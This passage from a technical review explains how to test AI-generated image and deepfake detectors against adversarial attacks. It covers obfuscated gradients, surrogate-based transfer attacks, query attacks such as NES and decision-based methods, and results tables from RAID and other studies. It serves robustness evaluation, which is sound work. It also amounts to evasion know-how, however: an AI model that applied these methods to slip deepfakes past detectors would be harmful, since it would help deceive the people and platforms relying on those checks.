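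Suppose the toy detector's operator adds a step that rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD moves each value according to the sign of its gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the values unchanged. The attack's success rate is then 0%, and the detector appears perfectly robust.

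An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it and compute the direction from the original weights. With a budget of 8/255, about half of the values then cross a rounding boundary and jump by 16, and the rest don't change. The average shift is still 8, so the log-odds fall by about 47, as they would without the rounding. The rounding therefore gives no protection, even though it disables the standard attack.

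Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven of them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three types of obfuscated gradient, each of which requires a different change to the attack.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, as in the rounding example. The tester can run the real preprocessing to compute the score but substitute a simpler function to compute the gradient, a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). If the preprocessing barely changes the image, the gradient can often be computed as if the step did nothing. Alternatively, the tester can build a smooth approximation of the step. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of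 Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a PGD attack on twelve detectors at once that includes a differentiable simulation of JPEG compression at quality 80, so each gradient reflects the compressed image the detectors would receive. The attack minimises a weighted sum of the twelve scores, with the weights set to balance easy and difficult detectors.

**Stochastic gradients** vary from one run to the next because the detector crops, resizes or adds noise at random. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random draws before each step. Carlini and colleagues suggest first running the attack with the randomness held constant. If it still fails, the attack is probably broken.

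Randomized detectors also complicate the counting of restarts. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that a randomized classifier that can reject images will eventually reject even an unaltered image if it is submitted often enough. Counting only the worst of many attempts would treat that chance rejection as a successful attack. The tester should score each altered file repeatedly and report how often the attack succeeds.

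**Exploding or vanishing gradients** are too large or too small to be useful, often because a defence passes the image through a network many times. They can also arise by accident. If a detector's log-odds reach 20, 32-bit arithmetic can round the probability to exactly 1 and its gradient to exactly 0, so PGD stops changing the image. Computing the gradient from the log-odds instead of the probability avoids this.

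A useful control is to run the same attack on the detector with the defence removed. If the attack can't defeat the undefended detector, its failure against the defended one is not evidence that the defence works. Defences that seemed robust have often failed under closer examination. Carlini and Farid, citing Athalye's paper and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) by Tramèr and colleagues, wrote that almost all proposed defences had proved ineffective, with accuracy falling to 0% even under small perturbations.

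AutoAttack, the four-attack test described earlier, leaves less room for tester error because it standardises the attacks and their settings. The user chooses little beyond the norm and the budget. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for the smallest successful change. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), its restarts begin at half the distance of the best solution so far, so that later runs look for a smaller change. The fourth attack is a random search that uses scores instead of gradients, which helps when the gradients are misleading.

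AutoAttack's standard settings make results easier to compare across studies, but they don't adapt the attack to a particular detector, such as one that rounds its inputs or refuses uncertain cases. Failing AutoAttack shows that a detector is vulnerable, but if it passes, testers still need to run an attack designed for it.

### Signs of a weak test

Some results are impossible if the attack is working properly. Carlini and colleagues list several that a reader can check without rerunning anything:

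- **Accuracy rises with the budget.** Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a larger budget can't leave a competent attacker worse off.
- **One step beats many.** PGD should do at least as well as FGSM. If it doesn't, the tester should plot the score against the step number for a single file. The score of a fake should mostly fall, and if it jumps around, the steps are probably too large.
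- **A black-box attack beats the white-box attack.** Someone with the parameters can always run the black-box attack too. The files on which only the black-box attack succeeds are the place to look for the fault.
- **The attack fails without a limit.** An attacker who may change anything can replace the fake with a real photograph, so the success rate has to reach 100%.

Mądry and colleagues' results on handwritten digits include a mild case of the third sign. White-box FGSM left the network's accuracy at 95.6%, while FGSM computed on a network of a different design left it at 95.4%. The gap is tiny, but white-box FGSM was indeed missing attacks that would have succeeded, since PGD with restarts reduced the accuracy to 89.3%.

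Passing all these checks doesn't make a test sound. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their entire checklist.

### When accuracy rises with the budget

Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, show why it is worth examining more than a detector's accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 detector on photographs and Stable Diffusion images, then attacked 8,000 of each.

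| Attack | Budget | Accuracy | Fakes still caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.8% | 7,981 | 14 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 44.7% | 531 | 1,378 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 48.2% | 523 | 811 |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 50.9% | 520 | 380 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 35.5% | 63 | 2,391 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 40.3% | 7 | 1,562 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 40.6% | 0 | 1,508 |

Under FGSM, accuracy rises from 44.7% to 50.9% as the budget grows. This could be because FGSM always takes a step the size of the whole budget and can overshoot. PGD should correct this, and it lowers accuracy more than FGSM at every budget, but accuracy still rises with the budget, from 35.5% to 40.6%.

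The last two columns show that the rise in accuracy comes entirely from the photographs. As the budget grows, PGD works as it should against fakes, with the number the detector still catches falling from 63 to 7 to 0, but it makes the detector flag fewer photographs. The 2,391 altered photographs that fooled the detector at 0.01 are also allowed at 0.05, so reusing them would reduce the accuracy at 0.05 to 35.1% or lower.

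The step size is a plausible cause. Yumlembam and colleagues used ten steps, each one third of the budget. At a budget of 0.05, a single step is about 0.017, which is more than the smallest budget allows in total, so the attack may skip small changes that would have worked. Repeating the test with a step of 0.003 and more iterations would show whether this is the reason.

PGD can therefore hide every fake in the test from this detector. An attacker could also get at least 2,391 photographs (30%) flagged, and possibly many more. Yumlembam and colleagues describe this difference between fakes and photographs as an asymmetry in the model's robustness. That agrees with Carlini and Farid's finding that real images are harder to attack, but the size of the difference can't be measured with an attack that becomes less effective as its budget grows.

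The budgets also need converting before anyone compares them with those in other studies. Yumlembam and colleagues rescaled the colour values before attacking, dividing each channel by about 0.225, and appear to have applied the budgets on that scale. If so, 0.01 is about 0.6/255 and 0.05 is about 2.9/255, and the detector missed every fake at well under half the common budget of 8/255.

The same study tested whether rejecting images the detector was uncertain about would protect it from attack. One measure of uncertainty came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is less certain about images unlike its training data. Under PGD, this measure led to the rejection of at least 99.7% of the images the detector had misclassified and the acceptance of 70 to 78% of those it had classified correctly. But the attacks targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attacker would lower the fake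 score and the uncertainty together, for instance by minimising a weighted sum of the two. Until someone runs that attack, the 99.7% applies only to attackers who ignore the rejection step.

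## Testing with attacks built on other detectors

An attacker who can't get a detector's parameters can run any white-box attack on another detector, called a surrogate, and then submit the altered file to the target. This transfer attack needs no answers from the target, so an operator can't stop it by limiting how many files each user may check. It also takes a tester little effort, because the same altered files can be tried on any number of targets. Published success rates run from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending mainly on the surrogate and on how strong the attack is.

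### A weak surrogate against a better target

For their black-box test, Carlini and Farid trained a surrogate detector using ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50 in Wang's detector. They prepared its training images only with random crops and mirror flips, while Wang's group had also blurred and compressed theirs. They also trained the surrogate from scratch instead of starting, as Wang's group did, from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The surrogate reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.96 for Wang's detector.

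Carlini and Farid then ran their bit-flipping attack on the surrogate, changing no colour value by more than 1/255. The surrogate's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.003. On the same files, the target's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22. The researchers call this transfer attack the weakest of their attacks and the most realistic.

The surrogate's AUC of 0.003 helps to explain why the attack worked on the target. An AUC that low means that the attack pushed the fakes well past the surrogate's threshold, so the target could score them somewhat differently and still classify them as real. Both detectors were trained on ProGAN images, which also favoured the attacker.

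### Why a perturbation carries over

Carlini and Farid's explanation is that classifiers trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, express the similarity as something a tester can measure. For small changes, a detector's loss rises roughly in a straight line. If the attacker moves a file by an ℓ2 distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

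ε × ‖∇ℓ‖₂ × cos θ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss, and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the surrogate is the target itself, the cosine is 1 and the formula gives the white-box result. As long as the straight-line approximation holds, a transfer attack with the same budget can't do better than the white-box attack.

A target with large gradients is therefore vulnerable to many surrogates, and a surrogate is useful to the extent that its gradient points the same way as the target's. Demontis and colleagues add a third influence, which is how much the surrogate's loss would change if someone retrained it on a different sample of the same kind of data. If the loss would change a lot, the surrogate is unstable, and an attack on it may exploit a quirk that no other model shares. Simpler, more strongly regularised models tend to be more stable and so make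 better surrogates, but this comparison only makes sense between models trained with the same algorithm. The experiments behind these claims tested classifiers for handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, not forensic detectors.

The effect of alignment is easy to calculate for the toy detector from the white-box tests, which multiplies each of 150,528 colour values by a weight of plus or minus 0.01. The attacker now has to take the signs of the weights from a surrogate. Some of those signs are wrong, and each wrong sign cancels the effect of a right one.

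| Signs the surrogate gets right | Fall in log-odds for a change of 1/255 | Change needed to bring an 88% score down to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (white-box) | 5.9 | 0.3/255 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.7/255 |
| 55% | 0.6 | 3.4/255 |
| 50% | 0 | No change is large enough |

A surrogate that is right only slightly more than 50% of the time is still useful, because the small advantage adds up over the many values being perturbed. A poorer surrogate requires a larger perturbation budget. Below 50%, the perturbation makes the target detector more likely to flag the input, so the success rate can be negative.

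*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, calls the reasons attacks transfer between separately trained networks unknown. It cites a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers learn fragile statistical patterns in the dataset, so an attack on those patterns would work whatever the architecture. The survey also notes that attacks rarely transfer when the attacker wants one particular wrong label out of many. That difficulty does not arise with a detector that only answers "real" or "fake", because each file has only one wrong answer.

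### When the attack stops too early

Earlier work in image forensics reached the opposite conclusion to Carlini and Farid. Barni, Kallas and colleagues (2018) tested whether attacks transfer between detectors in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics*. The detectors looked for two ordinary edits, shrinking an image and median filtering (replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood). The surrogate and target differed in network, training photographs or both, and the researchers tried two attacks at two strengths each. The attacks fooled the surrogate on at least 98% of images. In 26 of the 32 combinations, they fooled the target on fewer than 20%, and often on almost none. Barni and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples generally don't transfer in image forensics, unlike in ordinary image recognition.

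The six exceptions, with success rates from 69% to 94%, all came from the stronger settings. The stronger version of the iterated gradient-sign attack changed the image by about 2.5 grey levels on average, against about 0.25 for the weaker one. The stronger version transferred in all four tests on median filtering but in only one of the four on resizing. Barni and colleagues reported that it left visible artefacts, especially in smooth areas, so they had some reason to discount it.

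In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics* (2020), a follow-up by some of the same authors, Li, Tondi and colleagues attributed the problem to the stopping rule. Popular attack software looks for the smallest change that works and stops once the surrogate misclassifies the file, which leaves the file close to the surrogate's decision boundary. A target with a slightly different boundary will still classify it correctly. Li and colleagues made the attack continue until the surrogate's raw output for the wrong class exceeded its output for the right one by a margin c. The table shows how PGD transferred from one median-filtering detector to another with a different architecture. The sizes of the changes are converted from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios.

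| Required margin c | Target fooled | Typical change per pixel, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 0.1 |
| 12 | 55.0% | 0.6 |
| 12.5 | 79.0% | 0.9 |
| 13 | 94.6% | 1.4 |

The attacks fooled the surrogate on almost every image in all four rows, so a tester who looked only at the surrogate would see no difference between the rows. The change in the first row is so small that an ordinary image file could hardly store it, so poor transfer at that size is weak evidence about the target.

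Larger margins didn't always make attacks transfer better. For resizing, transfer rose from at most 2% to between 52% and 84% in the main tests, but with one pairing it never got much above 20%. In another, raising the margin from 80 to 100 lowered one attack's success rate from 85.2% to 80.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that some files moved so far that they crossed the target's boundary a second time and were classified correctly. A tester should therefore try several margins or budgets.

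### Different crops of the same face

Deepfake video adds an obstacle that has little to do with decision boundaries. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues, 2021) examines the top three entries in the DeepFake Detection Challenge, a competition to detect face swaps. Each entry finds the face in a frame, crops and resizes it, and passes it to a neural network. It then combines the scores from several frames into a verdict on the video.

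Two detectors may crop the same face differently. If the target's crop starts a few pixels further to the left, every part of the perturbation reaches the network in the wrong place. Resizing also blends neighbouring changes together. Neekhara and colleagues fooled all the detectors they studied when they had full access, but their perturbations had limited success on other detectors, even though the detectors seemed to rely on similar parts of the image, such as the eyes, lips, teeth and the edge of the face.

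To address this, Neekhara and colleagues compute the attack over many random variations of the frame. At each step, the attacker shifts the frame, shrinks and re-enlarges it, or adds noise, then averages the loss over the results. A perturbation that works across these variations should also work with the target's unknown crop. They report that this improved transfer significantly. They used the same approach to compute a single pattern that someone with no technical expertise could add to every frame of any video.

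A transfer test on video that skips this step may only measure a mismatch between two face croppers. The tester can check by giving the target network the surrogate's crop directly. If the attack then works, the network itself is vulnerable and only the difference in cropping had blocked the attack.

### How RAID tests transfer

RAID gives testers a fixed set of attacked images, so they don't have to train surrogates. Eddoubi and colleagues started with 4,800 photographs and used each one's caption to generate one fake with each of Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL and DeepFloyd IF. They matched each fake's file format and compression to those of the photograph, so that a detector couldn't tell the two apart by those properties alone. They then attacked all 24,000 images, including the photographs, with three methods at three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255), which produced 216,000 attacked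 images (172,800 fakes and 43,200 photographs).

They computed the attacks on seven detectors together.

| Detector | Design | AUC on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues* | ResNet-50 | 0.99 |
| Corvi and colleagues* | Modified version of Wang's, keeping more fine detail | 0.99 |
| Ojha and colleagues* | Linear classifier on CLIP | 0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues, first version | ConvNeXt, a convolutional network | 0.94 |
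| Koutlis and Papadopoulos | Extends Ojha's with CLIP's intermediate layers | 0.88 |
| Cavia and colleagues* | Judges patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues, second version | CLIP | 0.73 |

The asterisks mark detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues retrained. With their published parameters, Wang's and Cavia's detectors had AUCs of 0.46 and 0.45 on these images, so perturbations computed on those versions would have been of little use.

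The main attack is PGD on the average of the seven losses. It runs for only 10 steps because a longer attack tends to overfit the surrogates. In a trial, going from 10 steps to 30 changed the success rate by at most 4.6 percentage points. In a white-box test, by contrast, stopping after 10 steps can make a detector look more robust than it is.

Eddoubi and colleagues measured transfer in three ways. They attacked each detector alone and tried the result on the other six. They then attacked six together and tested the seventh, which they call leave-one-out. Finally, they ran the released images through detectors that had played no part in the attack. Someone who has only downloaded RAID can run only the last kind of test. The released perturbations were built using all seven detectors, so testing one of the seven on them would be partly white-box.

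### Which surrogates work against which targets

The table shows the percentage fall in AUC at 16/255. Each row is a surrogate and each column is a target. Cells where the two are the same detector are white-box results.

| Attack computed on | Chen (CLIP) | Koutlis | Ojha | Corvi | Wang | Chen (ConvNeXt) | Cavia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen (CLIP) | 100 | 95.4 | 91.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 46.3 | 27.8 |
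| Koutlis | 89.3 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 52.4 | 31.8 |
| Ojha | 95.3 | 92.4 | 100 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 21.6 | 28.6 |
| Corvi | 7.5 | 41.4 | 9.9 | 100 | 99.3 | 90.8 | 59.4 |
| Wang | 2.2 | 35.2 | 7.3 | 93.3 | 100 | 65.9 | 56.5 |
| Chen (ConvNeXt) | 17.0 | 26.9 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 96.9 | 34.5 |
| Cavia | 0.6 | 18.5 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 100 |
| The six others together | 97.6 | 94.3 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 73.5 | 78.2 | 54.7 |

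The three CLIP-based detectors are highly vulnerable to attacks computed on one another. The same attacks barely affect Corvi's and Wang's detectors, but attacks computed on either of those two are highly effective against the other. According to Eddoubi and colleagues, De Rosa and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* that attacks don't easily transfer between CLIP-based and convolutional detectors in either direction. RAID's results mostly match this, though perturbations computed on Corvi's detector still reduced the AUC of Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector by 41.4%.

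Attacks may transfer between two detectors in only one direction. Those built on Corvi's detector transfer very well to Chen's ConvNeXt (90.8%), but those built on ConvNeXt transfer poorly to Corvi's (7.7%). In Demontis's terms, the difference might come from the sizes of the targets' gradients, or from the fact that real detectors aren't linear. Gradient alignment can't explain it, because the angle between two gradients is the same in both directions.

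Attacks computed on five of the six possible surrogates succeed against the retrained Wang detector 3.6% to 5.5% of the time, so a tester who picked one surrogate at random would probably call the detector robust. The sixth surrogate, Corvi's detector, gives 99.3%. The ensemble of all six gives 73.5%, which is lower because the perturbation has to fool the other five detectors as well. The best single surrogate beats the ensemble for six of the seven targets, but an attacker has to know which surrogate that is. Every attack computed on a single surrogate also had little effect on at least one target, so the ensemble is the safer choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the target.

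One white-box result shows two of the signs of a weak test described earlier. The white-box attack on Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector reduces its AUC by 93.7%, but transfer attacks reduce it more, by 95.4% from Chen's CLIP detector and 94.3% from the six-detector ensemble. The white-box reduction also shrinks as the budget grows, from 96.1% at 8/255 to 93.7% at 16/255 and 91.6% at 32/255. The white-box attack was therefore under-optimised, and a properly optimised one would reduce AUC by at least 96.1% at 16/255. A plausible cause is the step size, which Eddoubi and colleagues tripled for the two larger budgets because that suited the ensemble attack. At 16/255, one step covers almost half the budget.

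### What relatives in the surrogate pool do to the result

Leave-one-out testing removes the target from the surrogate pool but keeps related detectors. When Wang's detector is the target, the pool still includes Corvi's modified version of it, and when a CLIP-based detector is the target, the pool still includes two others built on CLIP. The results are lower for detectors from outside the pool.

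| Targets at 16/255 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The seven detectors, each left out in turn | 54.7–97.6% |
| Five independently trained detectors | 20.0–81.1% |
| Four baselines that Eddoubi and colleagues built | 12.6–27.7% |

The leave-one-out figures are therefore best read as results for an attacker who has a detector similar to the target. They are realistic if the target uses a popular public design and too pessimistic otherwise.

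AUC losses varied widely across the five independently trained detectors. AIDE, Effort and DDD lost between 20.0% and 24.9% of their AUC. DDA's fell from 0.93 to 0.34, and OmniAID's fell from 0.78 to 0.15, so OmniAID usually rated a photograph as more suspicious than a fake. "Independently trained" means that these detectors weren't involved in making RAID. They may still share components with the surrogates, so anyone testing a new detector should compare its backbone and training data with those of the surrogates.

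The four baselines help to separate those two kinds of relationship. Each is a linear classifier on a pre-trained network: two versions of DINOv2, a small vision transformer and CoDE, a network trained to detect generated images. All four were trained on the same dataset as the four retrained surrogates, yet the two DINOv2 detectors and the small transformer were less affected than any of the five independently trained detectors. CoDE lost 27.7% of its AUC, slightly more than AIDE, Effort and DDD. Attacks computed on Cavia's detector reduced the AUCs of Wang's, Corvi's and Ojha's detectors by less than 8%, although it shares that dataset with them. Shared training images alone therefore seem to cause little transfer, which suggests that a shared backbone or a closely related design matters more.

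A tester could measure this directly by leaving out a whole family at a time, for example by attacking Wang's detector without using Corvi's. The single-surrogate results suggest that the success rate would be well below 73.5%, though an ensemble of distant surrogates can succeed more often than any one of them.

The transfer results don't seem to depend on the four generators. Eddoubi and colleagues repeated the leave-one-out attack on images from 11 other generators and got average success rates of 39.8% to 97.1% at 16/255. The success rates also changed very little with three random starts, so the results don't depend on a lucky starting point.

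A low attack success rate on RAID doesn't establish that a detector is robust. Cavia's detector had the lowest rate of the seven under leave-one-out testing, at 54.7%, but the white-box attack reduced its AUC to 0.00. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore describe RAID as a one-directional screen, meaning that a failure is informative but a pass is only encouraging.

### Checking against random noise

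Any large enough disturbance will lower a detector's AUC, so a transfer test needs a control such as the random-noise comparison described earlier. Eddoubi and colleagues used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the budget and clipped anything beyond the limit. This noise reduced the AUC of the seven detectors by at most 15.9% on average, far less than the attack did.

The difference is much less clear for the baselines. At 16/255, the two DINOv2 detectors and the small transformer lost 12.6% to 14.7% of their AUC, which is within the range that plain noise produced on the original seven. At 32/255, they lost 17.8% to 21.8%, slightly above that range. Noise may affect these three detectors less than the original seven, in which case some of the loss is real transfer, but confirming this would require a noise test on the same three.

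The control could also be a little stricter. Noise cut off in this way has a typical size of about 0.7 times the limit, while PGD pushes many values to the limit. Randomly flipping the sign of each change in the finished perturbation would be a better match, because it keeps every change the same size and randomizes only the direction.

### Choosing the ensemble attack

RAID includes two alternatives to PGD: the Common Weakness Attack (CWA) and APGD, AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD. The success rates below come from leave-one-out tests.

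| Budget | PGD, mean | APGD, mean | CWA, mean | PGD on Wang | CWA on Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70.6% | 72.0% | 85.7% | 53.8% | 93.7% |
| 16/255 | 81.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% | 73.5% | 95.0% |
| 32/255 | 88.7% | 89.9% | 89.5% | 95.8% | 96.3% |

The choice of attack matters most at the smallest budget. In the earlier comparison for the retrained Wang detector at 8/255, PGD succeeded 100% of the time with the detector's parameters and 53.8% without them. With the same surrogates and budget, CWA succeeds 93.7% of the time without the parameters, so most of the apparent protection from withholding them came from using a weaker attack.

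CWA isn't always the better choice. Against Ojha's detector, its success rate falls as the budget grows, from 90.6% to 87.5% and then to 70.9%. All three attacks used the step sizes and number of steps that Eddoubi and colleagues selected for PGD, and those settings may not suit CWA at larger budgets.

*TransferBench* (2025), by Brau, Pintor and colleagues, is a broader comparison of 13 ensemble attacks in 17 combinations of surrogates and targets. According to Eddoubi and colleagues, it found that averaging the surrogates' losses works at least as well as more elaborate methods. Their own results agree only at 32/255. At 8/255 and 16/255, CWA beat PGD on all seven targets. A tester who can run only one attack could reasonably start with plain averaging, but should add CWA before reporting that a detector withstood small perturbations.

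### A competition with two hidden detectors

The 2025 challenge "Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors" tested whether attacks transfer to detectors that the attackers hadn't seen. The organisers supplied 1,403 generated images and two detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and kept two more hidden until the final evaluation. The hidden detectors were a vision transformer, ViT-B16, and a DenseNet-121 that examined an image's frequencies instead of its colours.

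*Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (Göller, Graner and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came third. The team trained two surrogates, one of them a ViT-B16, and optimised the perturbations on these and the two supplied detectors.

| Detector | Available to the team | Attacked images classified as real |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 98.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Yes | 98.0% |
| ViT-B16 | No | 3.2% |
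| DenseNet-121 on frequencies | No | 3.9% |

Even the last two figures may overstate the attack's success, because the scoring counts every image that a detector accepts, including any it would have accepted without the attack.

Göller and colleagues had correctly guessed the architecture of one hidden detector, but this made almost no difference. They suspect that differences in training explain the result. Their surrogates were trained on real faces from one collection, while the hidden detectors were trained on real faces from two. The contrast with RAID's CLIP-based detectors suggests that sharing an architecture helps an attacker much less than sharing the trained backbone.

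The rules also discouraged strong perturbations. An image earned its SSIM, a measure of similarity to the original, once for each detector it fooled. The team's images had an average SSIM of 0.93 and fooled about two detectors each. With perturbations as strong as RAID's at 16/255, where the average SSIM is 0.63, the team would have needed to fool each hidden detector about half the time to keep the same score. Göller and colleagues did use stronger perturbations on the higher-resolution images, which had an average SSIM of 0.87 and fooled the hidden transformer 5.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the other images. The challenge is therefore good evidence that nearly invisible perturbations can fail to transfer, but much weaker evidence about attackers who accept visible noise.

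## Testing through queries, and testing closed commercial detectors

The teams in the 2025 challenge received no output from the two hidden detectors, but many deployed detectors return a score or a verdict for every submitted file. A query attack uses this output to adjust a file and resubmits it, repeating the process until the detector accepts the file or the queries run out.

### How scores reveal a direction

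An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient without having the parameters. They add a faint pattern of random noise to a fake and submit that copy, then subtract the same pattern from the original and submit that copy too. If the first copy scores higher, the attacker should move the image against the pattern. One pattern gives very little information about any single pixel, so the attacker tries several and averages them, giving more weight to those that changed the score more. For m patterns u₁ to uₘ and noise of size σ, the estimate is

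g = 1/(2mσ) × Σᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ

The attacker then runs PGD with g in place of the gradient. This way of estimating it is called natural evolution strategies, or NES.

The attack can work even when the estimate is very poor. The toy detector from the white-box tests has 150,528 weights of plus or minus 0.01. With ten patterns, which take 20 queries, the attacker gets the sign right for only about 50.3% of the values. A step of 1/255 then lowers the log-odds by about 0.04, compared with 5.9 for someone who knows every sign. Lowering a fake's score from 88% to 50% takes about 50 steps, or 1,000 queries. The wrong moves mostly cancel from one step to the next, but they still leave a typical value about 7/255 from where it started, compared with 0.3/255 for the white-box attacker.

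With 100 patterns per step, the attack needs about 16 steps and 3,300 queries, and a typical value changes by only 4/255. An attacker can therefore save queries by accepting a larger change, so a success rate means little without both the query limit and the perturbation budget.

Other attacks do not use gradients. The Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, recolours randomly placed squares and keeps a change only if it helps the attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reviews 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and finds that random search tends to do better when the size of the change is capped, especially in ℓ∞, while gradient estimates are better for finding the smallest change.

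Rounded scores can also make a query attack fail. Random noise of 1/255 barely changes the toy detector's score of 88%. If a service rounds its scores to whole percentages, nearly every noisy copy comes back as 88%, the estimated gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress, which a tester could easily mistake for robustness. Noise of 16/255 shifts the score by about 2.5 points, which is still visible after rounding. The noisy copies can exceed the perturbation budget because only the final file has to stay within it. The tester should therefore try several noise sizes before concluding that a detector with rounded scores withstands query attacks.

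### Working from verdicts alone

If the detector returns only "real" or "fake", small changes to a fake that scores 88% produce the same verdict every time and the attacker learns nothing. Decision-based attacks get around this by starting from the other side:

1. Take an image that the detector already accepts, such as a real photograph.
2. Blend it with the fake and repeatedly halve the interval to find the point where the verdict flips. Ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.
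3. Submit slightly altered copies from that point. Near the boundary, small changes do flip the verdict, and averaging the changes that produce "real" gives a direction that leads away from the boundary.
4. Step in that direction, move back towards the fake until the verdict is about to flip, and repeat.

The attack starts with a photograph that the detector already accepts and uses queries to make it look like the fake. Success therefore has to mean that the image came within a stated distance of the fake before the queries ran out.

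An attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts usually needs many more queries than one who also sees its scores. Suya and colleagues report that the best decision-based attack succeeded 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while attacks that used every score almost always succeeded. The comparison appears in a discussion of attacks that must produce one chosen wrong label out of many, so the gap may be smaller in forensic tests.

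An attack that uses more information isn't always stronger. In one of their experiments, the classifier returned its top label and that label's score, and a decision-based attack that ignored the score mostly beat the two attacks designed to use it. A tester who has scores should therefore also run a decision-based attack.

### The 2021 tests on deepfake video

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) used NES to attack three detectors of manipulated faces. XceptionNet and MesoNet classify one frame at a time, and the third, a 3D network from the DeepFake Detection Challenge, classifies seven frames together. The attacker could see the probability that a frame was real or fake and knew how the system found and cropped faces, so only the classifier was a black box.

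The attack could change each value by at most 16/255, in up to 100 steps of 1/255. A second version averaged over random blurs, shifts, noise and resizing to help the perturbation survive later processing. The table gives the share of uncompressed frames (or seven-frame sequences, for the 3D network) that the detector classified as real. The figures in brackets are the largest change to any value, averaged over the frames or sequences.

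| Detector | White-box | Queries | Queries, with random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | 99.9% (1/255) | 94.7% (11/255) | 96.2% (12/255) |
| MesoNet | 98.2% (2/255) | 85.9% (16/255) | 86.4% (14/255) |
| 3D network | 100% (9/255) | 88.0% (16/255) | 88.2% (16/255) |

On XceptionNet and MesoNet, the first query attack averaged 985 queries per frame and the second averaged 2,153. The paper's text gives slightly higher success rates for the first attack (97.0% and 86.7%) than its table does, but the table's figures match the breakdown by type of manipulation.

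As in the toy example, the attacker made up for a poor gradient estimate with a much larger change. Against MesoNet, the first query attack used almost the whole budget on nearly every frame, so a larger budget might have raised the 85.9%. But Hussain and colleagues counted every frame classified as "real" after the attack, including any that the detector would have missed anyway. MesoNet's accuracy without an attack was only 77% to 90%, depending on how the fake was made.

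These detectors date from 2020 or earlier, but the number of queries per frame is still a useful guide. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. At 985 queries each, altering all of them takes about 295,000 queries. That would take about ten months with an allowance of 1,000 queries a day, and would cost nearly $3,000 at one cent per query. A service that returned one score for the whole video would give the attacker less information. Hussain and colleagues say that an operator can block this kind of attack by limiting queries, which is one reason they also studied transfer.

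### Recent tests on generated images

Query tests of current image detectors seem to be less common than transfer tests. RAID doesn't include any, and *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which presents a new detector, limits its black-box claims to attackers who can't query the detector. *TIGA* is an exception, comparing its own attack with four existing query attacks, each allowed 1,000 queries per image at 16/255. Its authors trained the four target detectors on faces from a single generator, and all four were over 95% accurate. The table gives the share of initially detected fakes that each attack got past the detector.

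| Attack | Queries | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, by transfer | 0 | 86.6% | 99.9% | 91.1% | 96.4% |
| PGD, by transfer | 0 | 28.2% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 94.4% |
| SimBA | Up to 1,000 | 78.6% | 84.3% | 68.7% | 51.9% |
| Square Attack | Up to 1,000 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| BruSLe | Up to 1,000 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 89.1% |
| R²BA | Up to 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |

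R²BA searches over ordinary edits (blur, JPEG compression, noise and lighting changes), whereas the other attacks add a pattern to the pixels. It still fooled the detectors almost every time.

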